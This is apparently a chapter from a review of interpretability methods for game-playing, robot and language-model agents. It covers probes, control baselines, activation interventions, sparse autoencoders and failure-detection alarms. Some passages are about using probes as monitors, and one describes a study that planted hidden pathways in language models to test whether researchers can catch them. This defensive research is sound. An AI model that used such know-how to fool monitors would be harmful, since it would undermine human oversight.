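A probe with enough weights and data may compute a concept that the network never computed. Probes on the raw input are the usual baseline, but they can be too easy to beat, because a network often represents its input with more numbers. AlphaZero's input has 8 × 8 × 119 = 7,616 numbers and each main layer outputs 16,384, so a linear probe on a layer has over twice as many numbers to combine as one on the input. McGrath and colleagues note that this is true even before training, which is why an untrained copy of the network is a useful second baseline.

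Neither baseline measures how much the probe can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read each word's part of speech (one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb) from the activations of ELMo, a language network. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to memorise each word's tag. The table shows the resulting selectivity, the measure that Lovering and colleagues later used for Hex.

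| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest learned random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

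Low selectivity can be partly due to the network being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompting-based probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags is due to the probe alone. A random tag still depends on the word, so a network that makes words easy to identify also makes random tags easier to predict.

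The method needs some adjustment for games because most chess positions, unlike words, don't recur. A probe that memorises a random label for each position in training therefore can't use those labels on new positions. A Sokoban researcher could instead assign a random direction to each local pattern of walls and boxes, since those patterns do recur. The rearranged Hex boards served a similar purpose.

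### When the label follows something simpler

High selectivity doesn't prove that a network encodes the property a probe is meant to detect. A probe for CoinRun's coin, for example, might actually read the wall at the end of the level. It could still beat the raw input, the untrained network and the control task, because the trained network may well represent the wall. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property.

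If researchers already suspect a particular correlate, they can design a control for it. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. This preserves the link between label and position but removes any other link between label and state, so any advantage over the control must come from something other than position. All 50 main probes beat the control, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

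The same design would work for Sokoban. A researcher could shuffle the box directions among squares with identical surroundings, then measure how much better the probe does on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. This would discount success on pushes that anyone could guess from the nearby squares, but not on those that follow from the rest of the board.

Changing the situation, as researchers did by moving CoinRun's coin, can also expose correlates that nobody suspected. Testing on new levels from the same generator can't expose them, because those levels contain the same correlations.

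Unbalanced classes are easier to handle. Researchers can weight every class equally in the score, as Bush and colleagues did with macro F1, or balance the data, as McGrath and colleagues did for yes-or-no concepts.

Balancing the data has a drawback if the concept is rare. Suppose a threat occurs in 1% of positions, and a probe correctly classifies 90% of positions with a threat and 90% of those without, giving it a balanced accuracy of 90%. In 10,000 ordinary positions, it would detect 90 of the 100 threats and raise 990 false alarms. Such a probe may be good evidence that the agent has the information, but it would make a poor monitor because most of its alarms would be false.

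### The same activations with different labels

A probe can also miss a concept because of how the labels were chosen. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the list of earlier moves. It is trained without any reward, so it isn't a reinforcement-learning agent. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who introduced it in 2022, labelled each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes predicted these labels poorly, but small neural-network probes predicted them well, so the network seemed to represent the board non-linearly.

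In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then worked very well on the same kind of network. The researchers could also change how the network represented a square by adding a vector to its activations, and its predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

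A linear probe for "black" can fail even though the network stores everything needed to work out a disc's colour. For an occupied square, let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1 and white when *m* × *t* = −1. If all four combinations of *m* and *t* are equally common, no weighted sum of the two predicts their product better than guessing.

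A low probe score is therefore evidence against a concept only as the researcher labelled it. Researchers could make the same mistake in chess, because AlphaZero always receives the board from the perspective of the player to move, so labels for White and Black may not match what the network computes. But a researcher who tries many sets of labels will eventually find one that works by chance. The relabelling in Othello is convincing because the vectors also changed the predicted moves in the right way.

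### When the intervention creates an unnatural state

An intervention can change behaviour by producing activations that never occur in normal play. Grant, Han and colleagues show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that even copying real activations can do this. Suppose a layer has two activations, and its normal states fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge of the circle. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues found activations outside the normal range with three common types of intervention on language models.

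An unnatural state does no harm if what is unnatural about it doesn't affect the later layers, but it can mislead researchers if it activates connections that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Even then, the intervention can prove that researchers are able to steer the agent, but not that the agent normally chooses its actions that way.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a small network whose three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*) for an input *x*. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third, so it equals *x*. The third unit carries the signal. The first changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but always stays at 0.

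Now run the network on *x* = 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patch in activations from *x* = 5, which are (5, 0, 5). Patch only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, a mixture of the first two units. Along this direction, the runs differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds

(4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0).

The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the input had been 5. The intervention succeeds without changing the unit that normally carries the signal.

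Makelov and colleagues detect such a pathway by removing the part of the direction that the next weights ignore and patching again. If the rest of the direction is dormant, most of the effect should disappear. They tried this on GPT-2, a language model, with sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". They trained directions to make the model answer "John". In the table, a reduction above 100% means the model preferred "John" on average.

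| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of one feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the main stream between layers | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the feed-forward layer lost most of its effect, while the one in the main stream kept nearly all of it. The first row is also a reason for caution, because a direction within a layer had a large effect even though copying the entire layer did not.

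Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test can also reject the right direction. In the three-unit network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part the network ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Rescaling the vector to length 1 brings the output back to 5, but so does rescaling what remains of the dormant direction. The toy network is therefore too simple for the test to distinguish the right direction from the dormant one, and the GPT-2 results are better evidence for the test.

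Wu and colleagues find those results weak as well. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they regard an intervention that changes at most 4.2% of the answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that several parts of a network often share a signal, so shifting the preference by almost half is still significant. The two groups also disagree about the word "illusion", because Wu and colleagues consider dormant pathways a real part of the network. The pathways are real, but one that becomes active only during an intervention can't explain how an agent normally plays.

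Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well researchers can detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways do nothing on any of the ordinary test sentences, and researchers can switch them off to see whether a successful intervention depended on them. One obvious check, measuring how far the changed activations lie from normal ones, did worse than guessing on one of the two tasks. Successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to normal than other successful interventions did.

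Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted every later unit to the range it has in normal runs with the same output, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. When false successes relied on pathways that drove single units out of their normal range, they lost more of their effect than real ones in 82% to 100% of comparisons. The test was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

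When directions were trained to produce an effect, 81% to 100% of their successes on the same task came mainly through the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied in a similar way on units outside their normal range. The figure rose to about 30% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, but only when the researchers barred the search from using the direction that normally carries the answer. Dormant pathways are therefore a serious risk for trained directions, but they probably don't explain most successful interventions.

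### How large an effect counts as evidence?

Random vectors of equal length show how much of an effect comes from disturbance alone. They are a tougher test in small layers than in large ones, because two random directions in a space of *d* dimensions typically have a cosine (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) of about 1/√*d*. This is 0.18 for the 32 activations at one Sokoban square and 0.008 for the 16,384 in an AlphaZero layer. A random vector in the Sokoban network therefore has a fair chance of pushing along a direction that matters, which may be one reason random vectors often changed the agent's route. In a very large layer, almost any meaningful vector will have a larger effect than random ones. A fairer comparison there would use vectors for unrelated concepts, or differences between activations on pairs of real inputs.

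Researchers should also vary the strength of the push. If a vector stands for a concept, a stronger push should produce more of the predicted behaviour, up to a point, and reversing the vector should often produce the opposite. Taufeeque and colleagues found that weak pushes might fail to change their Sokoban agent's plan and strong ones could make it act at random, so the team searched for the best strength for each probe. Choosing the strength on some cases and measuring the effect on others, as Sandmann and colleagues did in chess, stops the search from inflating the result.

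A larger effect isn't always better evidence of a real concept. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend comparing every trained direction with whole-state patching, which copies all the activations at the same place without any training. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a layer add up to the effect of the whole. Suppose that copying a whole layer raises the log odds of going left by 2, while copying one direction alone raises them by 6. The rest of the layer must then lower them by about 4. The direction has a larger effect than the whole layer because it leaves out the parts that lower the log odds, and leaving them out doesn't make it a purer version of the concept.

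Tanyel and Ayvaz studied a small language model that judged movie reviews, and trained a direction in its last state before the output. This direction moved the answer 3.0 times as far as replacing the whole input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, instead of training it to have a larger effect. Training a probe vector does not cause this problem, because it ignores the effect on behaviour, but a researcher can still push an agent further than any real change in the game would by multiplying the vector by a large number.

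The direction of the effect matters more than its size. Before the experiment, the researcher should predict which action will change and which abilities will stay the same, then count how often each prediction fails. Removing the CoinRun agent's buzzsaw feature is still the clearest example of such a specific effect.

Interventions can also miss a concept that the agent does use. Makelov and colleagues point to earlier evidence that backup components in language models can take over when researchers disable the usual ones. A solution can affect a chess network's output and still rank below another move in the last layer. So if an intervention doesn't change the agent's choice, that is weak evidence that the agent doesn't use the concept.

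### Readable features in untrained networks

Saliency researchers compare maps from trained and randomised networks, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need the same check. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored how well a model could use the description to identify the text that activated the feature. The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many cases, especially for the larger models.

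Most features in the random networks responded to one or a few particular words, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as more abstract features should. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has structure that an SAE can find, and that a random network may simply preserve it. A good description of a feature is therefore not evidence that training produced it.

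Board games seem less prone to this problem. Heap and colleagues note that Karvonen and colleagues got much better features from a trained chess network than from a random one. They think this may be because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, aren't necessarily rare in the way many word meanings are. Karvonen and colleagues also scored features against known facts about the board, which is a stricter test than whether a description fits.

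Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They made some SAEs keep random directions, or stay close to them, and made others keep random rules for when each feature is active. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's knowledge, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. However, the SAEs that only had to stay close to random directions still had plenty of room to learn, because their directions could turn by up to 37° during training in a space with thousands of dimensions.

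Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. When the features varied realistically in how often they occurred, three of the four types of SAE found only 7% to 9% of them, mainly the most common ones. Yet all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using features that don't match the real ones.

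Readable features aren't necessarily useful for steering either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them by interpretability and by how well their features steered the models. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.298, which fell to about zero when the researchers selected the features with the largest effect on the model's output. Researchers who use an SAE on an agent therefore need to compare its features with single channels and with the features of an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the agent, and test separately whether changing a feature changes the agent's behaviour.

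### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent moves through rooms that each contain a key. A probe predicts whether the agent will pick up the key before leaving the room. The probe's accuracy on new rooms is 90% for the trained agent, 84% for an untrained copy and 82% for the raw input. Always guessing "no", the more common answer, would be right 80% of the time.

The probe's 90% accuracy is only 10 points better than always answering "no", because the agent leaves the key in 800 of 1,000 rooms. A probe can score 90% by being right about all 800 of those rooms but only 100 of the 200 where the agent takes the key, so the researcher also needs to report how many pickups the probe finds.

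A linear probe can predict little from the raw screen. The untrained network adds 2 points just by transforming the screen, and training adds another 6, lowering the error rate from 16% to 10%. If the 1,000 rooms are independent, the standard error of this last difference is about 1.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Chance is a more plausible explanation if the rooms come from just 20 long episodes.

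The researcher can now conclude that training made some predictor of pickups easier to read. That predictor could be an intention to take the key, or just how close the key is. To tell which, the researcher could test rooms where the key is close but the agent usually leaves it.

Next, the researcher adds the probe's vector in rooms where the agent normally leaves the key. The agent now takes the key in 60% of them, but it also does so in 30% when the researcher adds random vectors of the same length instead. Disturbance alone could therefore account for half of the successes. In every 100 rooms, a random vector fails in 70. If the probe's vector works wherever a random one does, it also works in 30 of those 70, so its direction made the difference in about 43% of them.

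The 30% should be an average over many random vectors, and the spread of their scores matters. If most score between 25% and 35%, then 60% is good evidence that the tested direction has an effect. If the scores range from 0% to 90%, as they might in a small layer, a random vector could easily have scored 60%. Even with a narrow spread, the tested direction might just draw the agent towards any nearby object. The case for a concept of picking up keys would be much stronger if the agent took the key, ignored other objects and then finished the level normally, and stronger still if this also worked in rooms that differ from the training rooms. None of these results would show how the network computes the concept.

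### Which tests did the main studies run?

No major study of an agent has passed every test. McGrath and colleagues compared by far the most concepts with baselines but changed no activations. The most successful interventions in Sokoban used levels designed for the purpose. In the table, "passed" refers to the study's main concepts. A pass in a few examples is weaker than one in a large sample. "Local input" means the comparison used only the part of the board near the square in question.

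| Study | Reading beats a baseline | Holds in new situations | Beats a random or unrelated change | Has the predicted effect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilton and colleagues, CoinRun | No probes | Unclear when the coin moves | Not run | Passed for buzzsaws | Few |
| Mini and colleagues, maze | No probes | Passed when the cheese moves | Passed | Partly: weak far from the usual path | Some unexplained changes |
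| McGrath and colleagues, AlphaZero | Passed for many concepts | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Lovering and colleagues, Hex | Passed except for ladders | Partly: specially built boards | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Passed against local input | Passed in examples | Passed, most clearly for boxes | Passed on designed levels | Agent still had to solve the level |
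| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | Weak: compared with a fixed answer | Partly: some larger levels | Not run | Partly for boxes, mostly failed for the agent's path | Noted but not counted |
| *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Sokoban | Passed against local input | Passed on some larger levels | Passed for groups of channels | Passed for several mechanisms | Not counted |
| Jenner and colleagues, Leela | Passed against an untrained network | Not run | Passed | Passed mainly for sacrifices | Not counted |
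| Sandmann and colleagues, Leela | Early policies checked in play | Not run | Passed on general puzzles only | Partly: recovered 71.7% of lost solutions | 129 new failures against 519 gains |

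## Do the methods work on robot and language-model agents?

Most of the agents so far play games with exact rules, so researchers could check their labels against the true state of the board. In 2026, researchers applied the same methods to robots and to language models that navigate mazes or use websites. Many of these systems learned by copying demonstrations or predicting text, so the results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

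### Robot policies that copy demonstrations

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Engineers usually build one by taking a language model that can process images and training it further to copy recorded demonstrations.

All the robot policies below are imitators of this kind. They were trained without reward, so training did not directly favour representing a goal separately from the movements that reach it. OpenVLA represents each movement as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. In π0.5, a backbone processes images and language and feeds a separate network, the action expert, which outputs a series of movements at once. Most experiments use LIBERO, a simulated set of tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

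*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on OpenVLA and π0.5. The researchers judged 95 of 120 randomly sampled features interpretable because each consistently responded to a recognisable event or scene. But an interpretable feature may respond to only one recorded episode, so they trained a classifier to separate general features from memorised ones, using statistics such as the share of episodes in which a feature is active. The classifier labelled 99.6% of OpenVLA's features as memorised. For the backbone of π0.5, it labelled 97.4% as memorised after training on LIBERO and 89.2% after training on DROID, a larger and more varied collection of demonstrations.

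This trend fits the diversity hypothesis from CoinRun, but the researchers fitted a separate classifier for each dataset, using only 30 hand-labelled features each time. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) also criticises the SAEs for averaging all the tokens of a camera frame into one vector. Averaging can discard information the policy needs. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced π0.5's activations with an SAE's reconstruction. The policy succeeded 81% of the time when the SAE handled each token separately, but only 3% when it averaged them.

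Swann and colleagues also steered two of the general features. One was active when the gripper was above an object, just before a grasp. Adding its direction made the arm hover over the object without picking it up. The other was active while the arm carried something, and adding it made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. Each effect matches its feature's description and appeared in three tasks, which is good evidence that the policy uses them. The evidence would be stronger with success rates and a comparison with random directions.

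### Removing features from a robot policy

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) chose features by a rule instead of by eye. They marked the key points of the robot arm's path, grouped similar moments into events such as a grasp or a release, and ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at those events.

They first found that an SAE can rebuild a layer almost perfectly and still ruin the policy. In layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE accounted for 99.9% of the variation, but success fell from 68% to zero when its reconstruction replaced the real activations. Small errors can select the wrong step for a movement. The arm then often stopped, and because the camera image no longer changed, the policy kept producing movements close to zero. The researchers therefore left the SAE's errors out of their edits and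 changed only the chosen feature:

*h*′ = *h* + (α − 1)*f d*,

where *f* is the feature's activity, *d* is its direction, and α = 0 removes it. The table shows success rates in per cent after removing one feature at a time, averaged over the top features of each ranking.

| Where | No change | Features that change at events | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
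| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 73.0 |

OpenVLA clearly depends on the event features, but they aren't specific to one task, since removing features chosen for one task harmed other tasks about as much. In the action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature broke the policy. This shows that the network is sensitive there, but not much about what the features represent.

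Smaller changes were more informative. When Jin and colleagues multiplied a feature in the action expert by 1.5, the arm lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher than usual in one task. Another feature added 7.2 cm in a second task. The robot still succeeded in all 50 trials. But one of the two features came from the random sample, so the ranking by events wasn't needed to find it.

### Features of success and failure

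Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten long tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6% of the runs. They predicted whether each run succeeded from the model's average activations over the last 40 steps. The predictions had an AUC of 0.81 with SAE features and 0.80 with raw activations, where guessing gives 0.5. The SAE made the prediction easier to interpret but hardly more accurate.

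A warning is only useful while the robot can still recover. The researchers restarted the simulator from saved states to find each failed run's point of no return, after which the policy had an estimated chance of at most 10% of completing the task. Before that point, the AUC was 0.71 with SAE features and 0.65 with raw activations, a difference well within the uncertainty. A sensitive alarm caught 88% of failures in time but also went off in 64% of successful runs. A stricter alarm went off in 14% of successful runs but caught only 33% of failures in time.

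Some individual features closely tracked whether a run succeeded. Of the 30 runs that most activated feature 480, 29 failed, typically with the arm almost motionless beside its target. Of the 30 that most activated feature 1578, which was active while the arm carried an object towards a basket, 28 succeeded. But the tasks differed in difficulty. OpenVLA completed 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove and 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy, so a feature that only detected moka pots would also predict failure. The study's baseline, which always predicts the more common outcome at that moment, doesn't account for these differences between tasks. Feature 480's failures came from four tasks, so it probably isn't just a moka-pot detector. Rogers and colleagues present such features as possible explanations of failure, which only an intervention could confirm.

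Ahmed and colleagues ran more of the necessary checks. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "the bowl is grasped" and "the gripper will close next". A feature kept a concept as its name only if that concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active in new episodes. On OpenVLA, some names passed this test even on a task they had left out of the whole procedure. Single neurons, random directions, shuffled labels and an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the policy produced no names that passed on that task.

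To test whether the policy uses these features, the researchers held one at a high value while the simulated robot moved. For 12 of 14 movement concepts in OpenVLA, the arm then moved in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% before. Random directions had little effect. In π0.5, the features also controlled the arm, but in reverse, so a feature could reliably predict a movement and still push the arm the other way. Increasing the feature for moving along +x reduced movement in that direction from 36% of steps to 6%, compared with 48% when random features were increased.

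The named features also detected simulated failures of π0.5 with an AUC of 0.991, against 0.988 for the full activations. The alarm typically came 10 steps after the failure had begun. Recognising a failure in progress is easier than predicting one that the robot could still avoid, so this score is not directly comparable with the 0.71 that Rogers and colleagues reported. On a physical robot, the AUC was only 0.70 for one task and 0.60 for another, and neither was clearly better than chance. The explanations were less reliable than the alarms. A language model that used the active features to diagnose 48 OpenVLA failures named the right type of failure in 15 of them.

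### An object or a place?

A robot that reaches for a bowl may represent the bowl itself, or only the place where bowls were in the demonstrations. To test which, Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during one task and copied them into the same policy in a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the policy π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task.

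The researchers repeated the test on a physical arm with two tasks. The arm performed the recorded task instead of the instructed one in all 26 trials, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks were swapped. Random vectors of the same length had this effect in 1 of 48 trials. When they moved the original object 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials, sometimes closing its gripper on nothing.

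The researchers conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates rather than to objects. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they copied activations only from the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at every position that represents a coming movement. By those layers, the network may already have used the object's location to work out the movement. Copying the finished movement would then send the arm to the old place even if earlier layers represented objects well. Without the copied activations, the arm did go to the displaced object.

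The same study has a clearer example of information that a policy contains but often doesn't use. Probes could identify the type of instruction in every model with over 99% accuracy. Yet when told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 96.7% of 30 trials. With no instruction at all, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded at 96% of one set of tasks because the scene made the task obvious, but at only 12% where the same scene allowed several goals. For four of the five models, editing activations at the instruction's position restored the missing goal, while random edits did not. So most of these policies use a representation of the goal, but mainly when the scene leaves the goal open.

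### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B as it guides an agent through mazes written as text. OpenAI trained the model mainly to predict text and later used reward, but the researchers didn't train it on these mazes. The model sees the whole maze, reasons in writing and then chooses one move.

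The researchers read activations at the end of the prompt, after the maze, and trained probes to predict what each cell contained. On 11×11 mazes, a small neural network was right for 75.7% of cells and a linear probe for 39.1%. The decoded maps were blurred, and the probe often marked several cells around the real goal, though its top prediction was on average less than two steps away.

The paper concludes that the model represents the maze non-linearly. The design of the probe could also explain the gap, however. Both probes received the activations *z* together with a cell's coordinates, so the linear probe's score for a class *k*, such as "wall", was

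score = *w*ₖ · *z* + *a*ₖ*x* + *b*ₖ*y* + *c*ₖ.

The term *w*ₖ · *z* is the same for every cell of a maze, so the activations can only shift straight boundaries across the map. A probe of this form could not mark scattered walls, even if *z* encoded the position of every wall. A separate linear probe for each cell, as in the Othello studies, would be a fairer test.

The decoded maps partly explain the agent's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% would have been right on the decoded map. But some of these matches would occur by chance, because there are only four possible moves. Checking the same moves against maps decoded from other mazes would show how many. Over all moves, the agent's behaviour fit the real maze better than the decoded map, with about 87% of moves optimal in the real maze and 82.5% on the decoded map. The paper attributes this to forcing a blurred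 map to show a single position each for the agent and the goal.

After written reasoning, the probes' accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60%, while their accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Longer plans were hard to decode before or after the reasoning. The best probe got all of the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat here because mazes often require several moves in the same direction.

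The researchers made only preliminary interventions, in which they copied activations from a maze where the agent or goal was in a different place. This changed the model's move only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the maze or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the maze tokens is close to giving the model a different maze. The study therefore shows that a rough map and some upcoming moves can be decoded from the model's activations, but not that the model uses the particular representations the probes found.

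### What reinforcement learning changes in a language model

An agent trained from scratch by reward learns all its concepts during that training, whereas a language model already has many before reinforcement learning begins. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Features are numbered arbitrarily in each separately trained SAE, so they trained one SAE on activations pooled from the original model and all its later copies, which kept each feature's direction the same throughout.

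Only about ten features changed much, mainly in the late layers. The features that became more active marked arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Features for the people, things and units in a problem tended to become less active. So short training mostly changed how the model laid out its answers.

To test whether this explained the better scores, the researchers added the strengthened features to the original model. They counted an answer only if it was correct and in the required format. At the best strength they tried, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. Adding random directions did not produce the same peak. Accuracy changed much less when correct answers counted in any format. This is good evidence that the model uses these features, and that most of the early gain came from putting answers in the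 required format.

After 2,000 more training steps, mathematical accuracy without the format requirement rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues found a few arithmetic features whose removal greatly reduced accuracy, but adding them to the original model recovered little of the gain. They suggest that reasoning depends on a computation that develops over many steps, which a fixed vector can't supply. In a related model, they looked at 29 problems that only the trained version solved on its first choice of answer. The original model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts, so training had made existing solutions more likely. These models are small, and the results may not hold for larger ones trained for much longer.

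### Web agents that choose missing elements

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tasks on live websites. The prompt listed the available actions at each step, but 32.6% of the model's 2,071 actions weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a used car, it tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have. The model had learned from text and instructions, and the researchers did not train it to browse.

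A linear probe predicted whether the model would choose an impossible action, with an AUC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. Steering along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of these errors and turned 7% of valid actions into errors. If those rates held for the whole dataset, the share of impossible actions would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. An error counted as corrected if the new action was on the list of valid actions, whether or not it helped with the task.

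The direction affects behaviour, but it doesn't seem to represent a general concept of a missing element. When the researchers changed the list of actions from JSON, a structured data format, to a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. They also failed to find a small set of components responsible for the errors. The best combination of changes to attention heads and other components corrected only 8.9% of them. An SAE trained on ordinary text also had no clear features for the error.

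### What gets harder outside small games

The table sorts the studies by the four claims researchers can make about a concept. "Partly" in the last column means a limited test on new tasks or scenes.

| Study | How the agent learned | Decodable | Used | Mechanism known | Predictive in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swann and colleagues | Imitation | Yes | Yes, in examples | No | Partly |
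| Jin and colleagues | Imitation | Features track events | Yes, but not specific to a task | No | Not shown |
| Rogers and colleagues | Imitation | Yes, for failure | Not shown | No | Not shown |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Imitation | Yes | Yes, for movements | No | Partly: one new task |
| Grant and colleagues | Imitation | Yes, for instructions | Yes, for movements and goals | Only which part of the network | Partly: a moved object |
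| *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* | Mainly text prediction | Yes, roughly | Not shown | No | Not shown |
| Du and colleagues | Text prediction, then reward | Yes, for formatting | Yes, for formatting | No | Not shown |
| Aghzal and colleagues | Text prediction and instructions | Yes | Yes | No | Failed with a new list format |

No study of a robot or language-model agent explains a mechanism in as much detail as researchers have for Sokoban. One reason is that the Sokoban network has a separate set of activations for each square, so a researcher knows where to look for a planned push. A language model has no such grid, and the relevant information can be in different places from one step to the next. For example, when Aghzal and colleagues corrupted the list of actions, the web agent often still made the same choice, because it had used that element before and could copy it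 from its history.

It is also hard to create two situations that differ in only one respect. In Sokoban, a researcher can add a wall and change nothing else. Aghzal and colleagues removed the web agent's chosen action from the list, but this led the agent to name a missing element in only 38% of cases. After one different action, the two runs were on different pages and no longer comparable.

Many of the concepts also have no exact labels to check against. A simulator records where a bowl is and whether the robot's gripper has closed, but not whether the policy estimated the distance wrongly or selected the closing action too early. Researchers have to infer that from the same features they are trying to validate.

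A language model can write its plan down. After reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, and the move may already appear in the text. A probe that predicts the move at that point may be detecting a copy of the written answer. A researcher could test whether the model follows its written plan by changing one step in the text and checking whether the next move changes with it.
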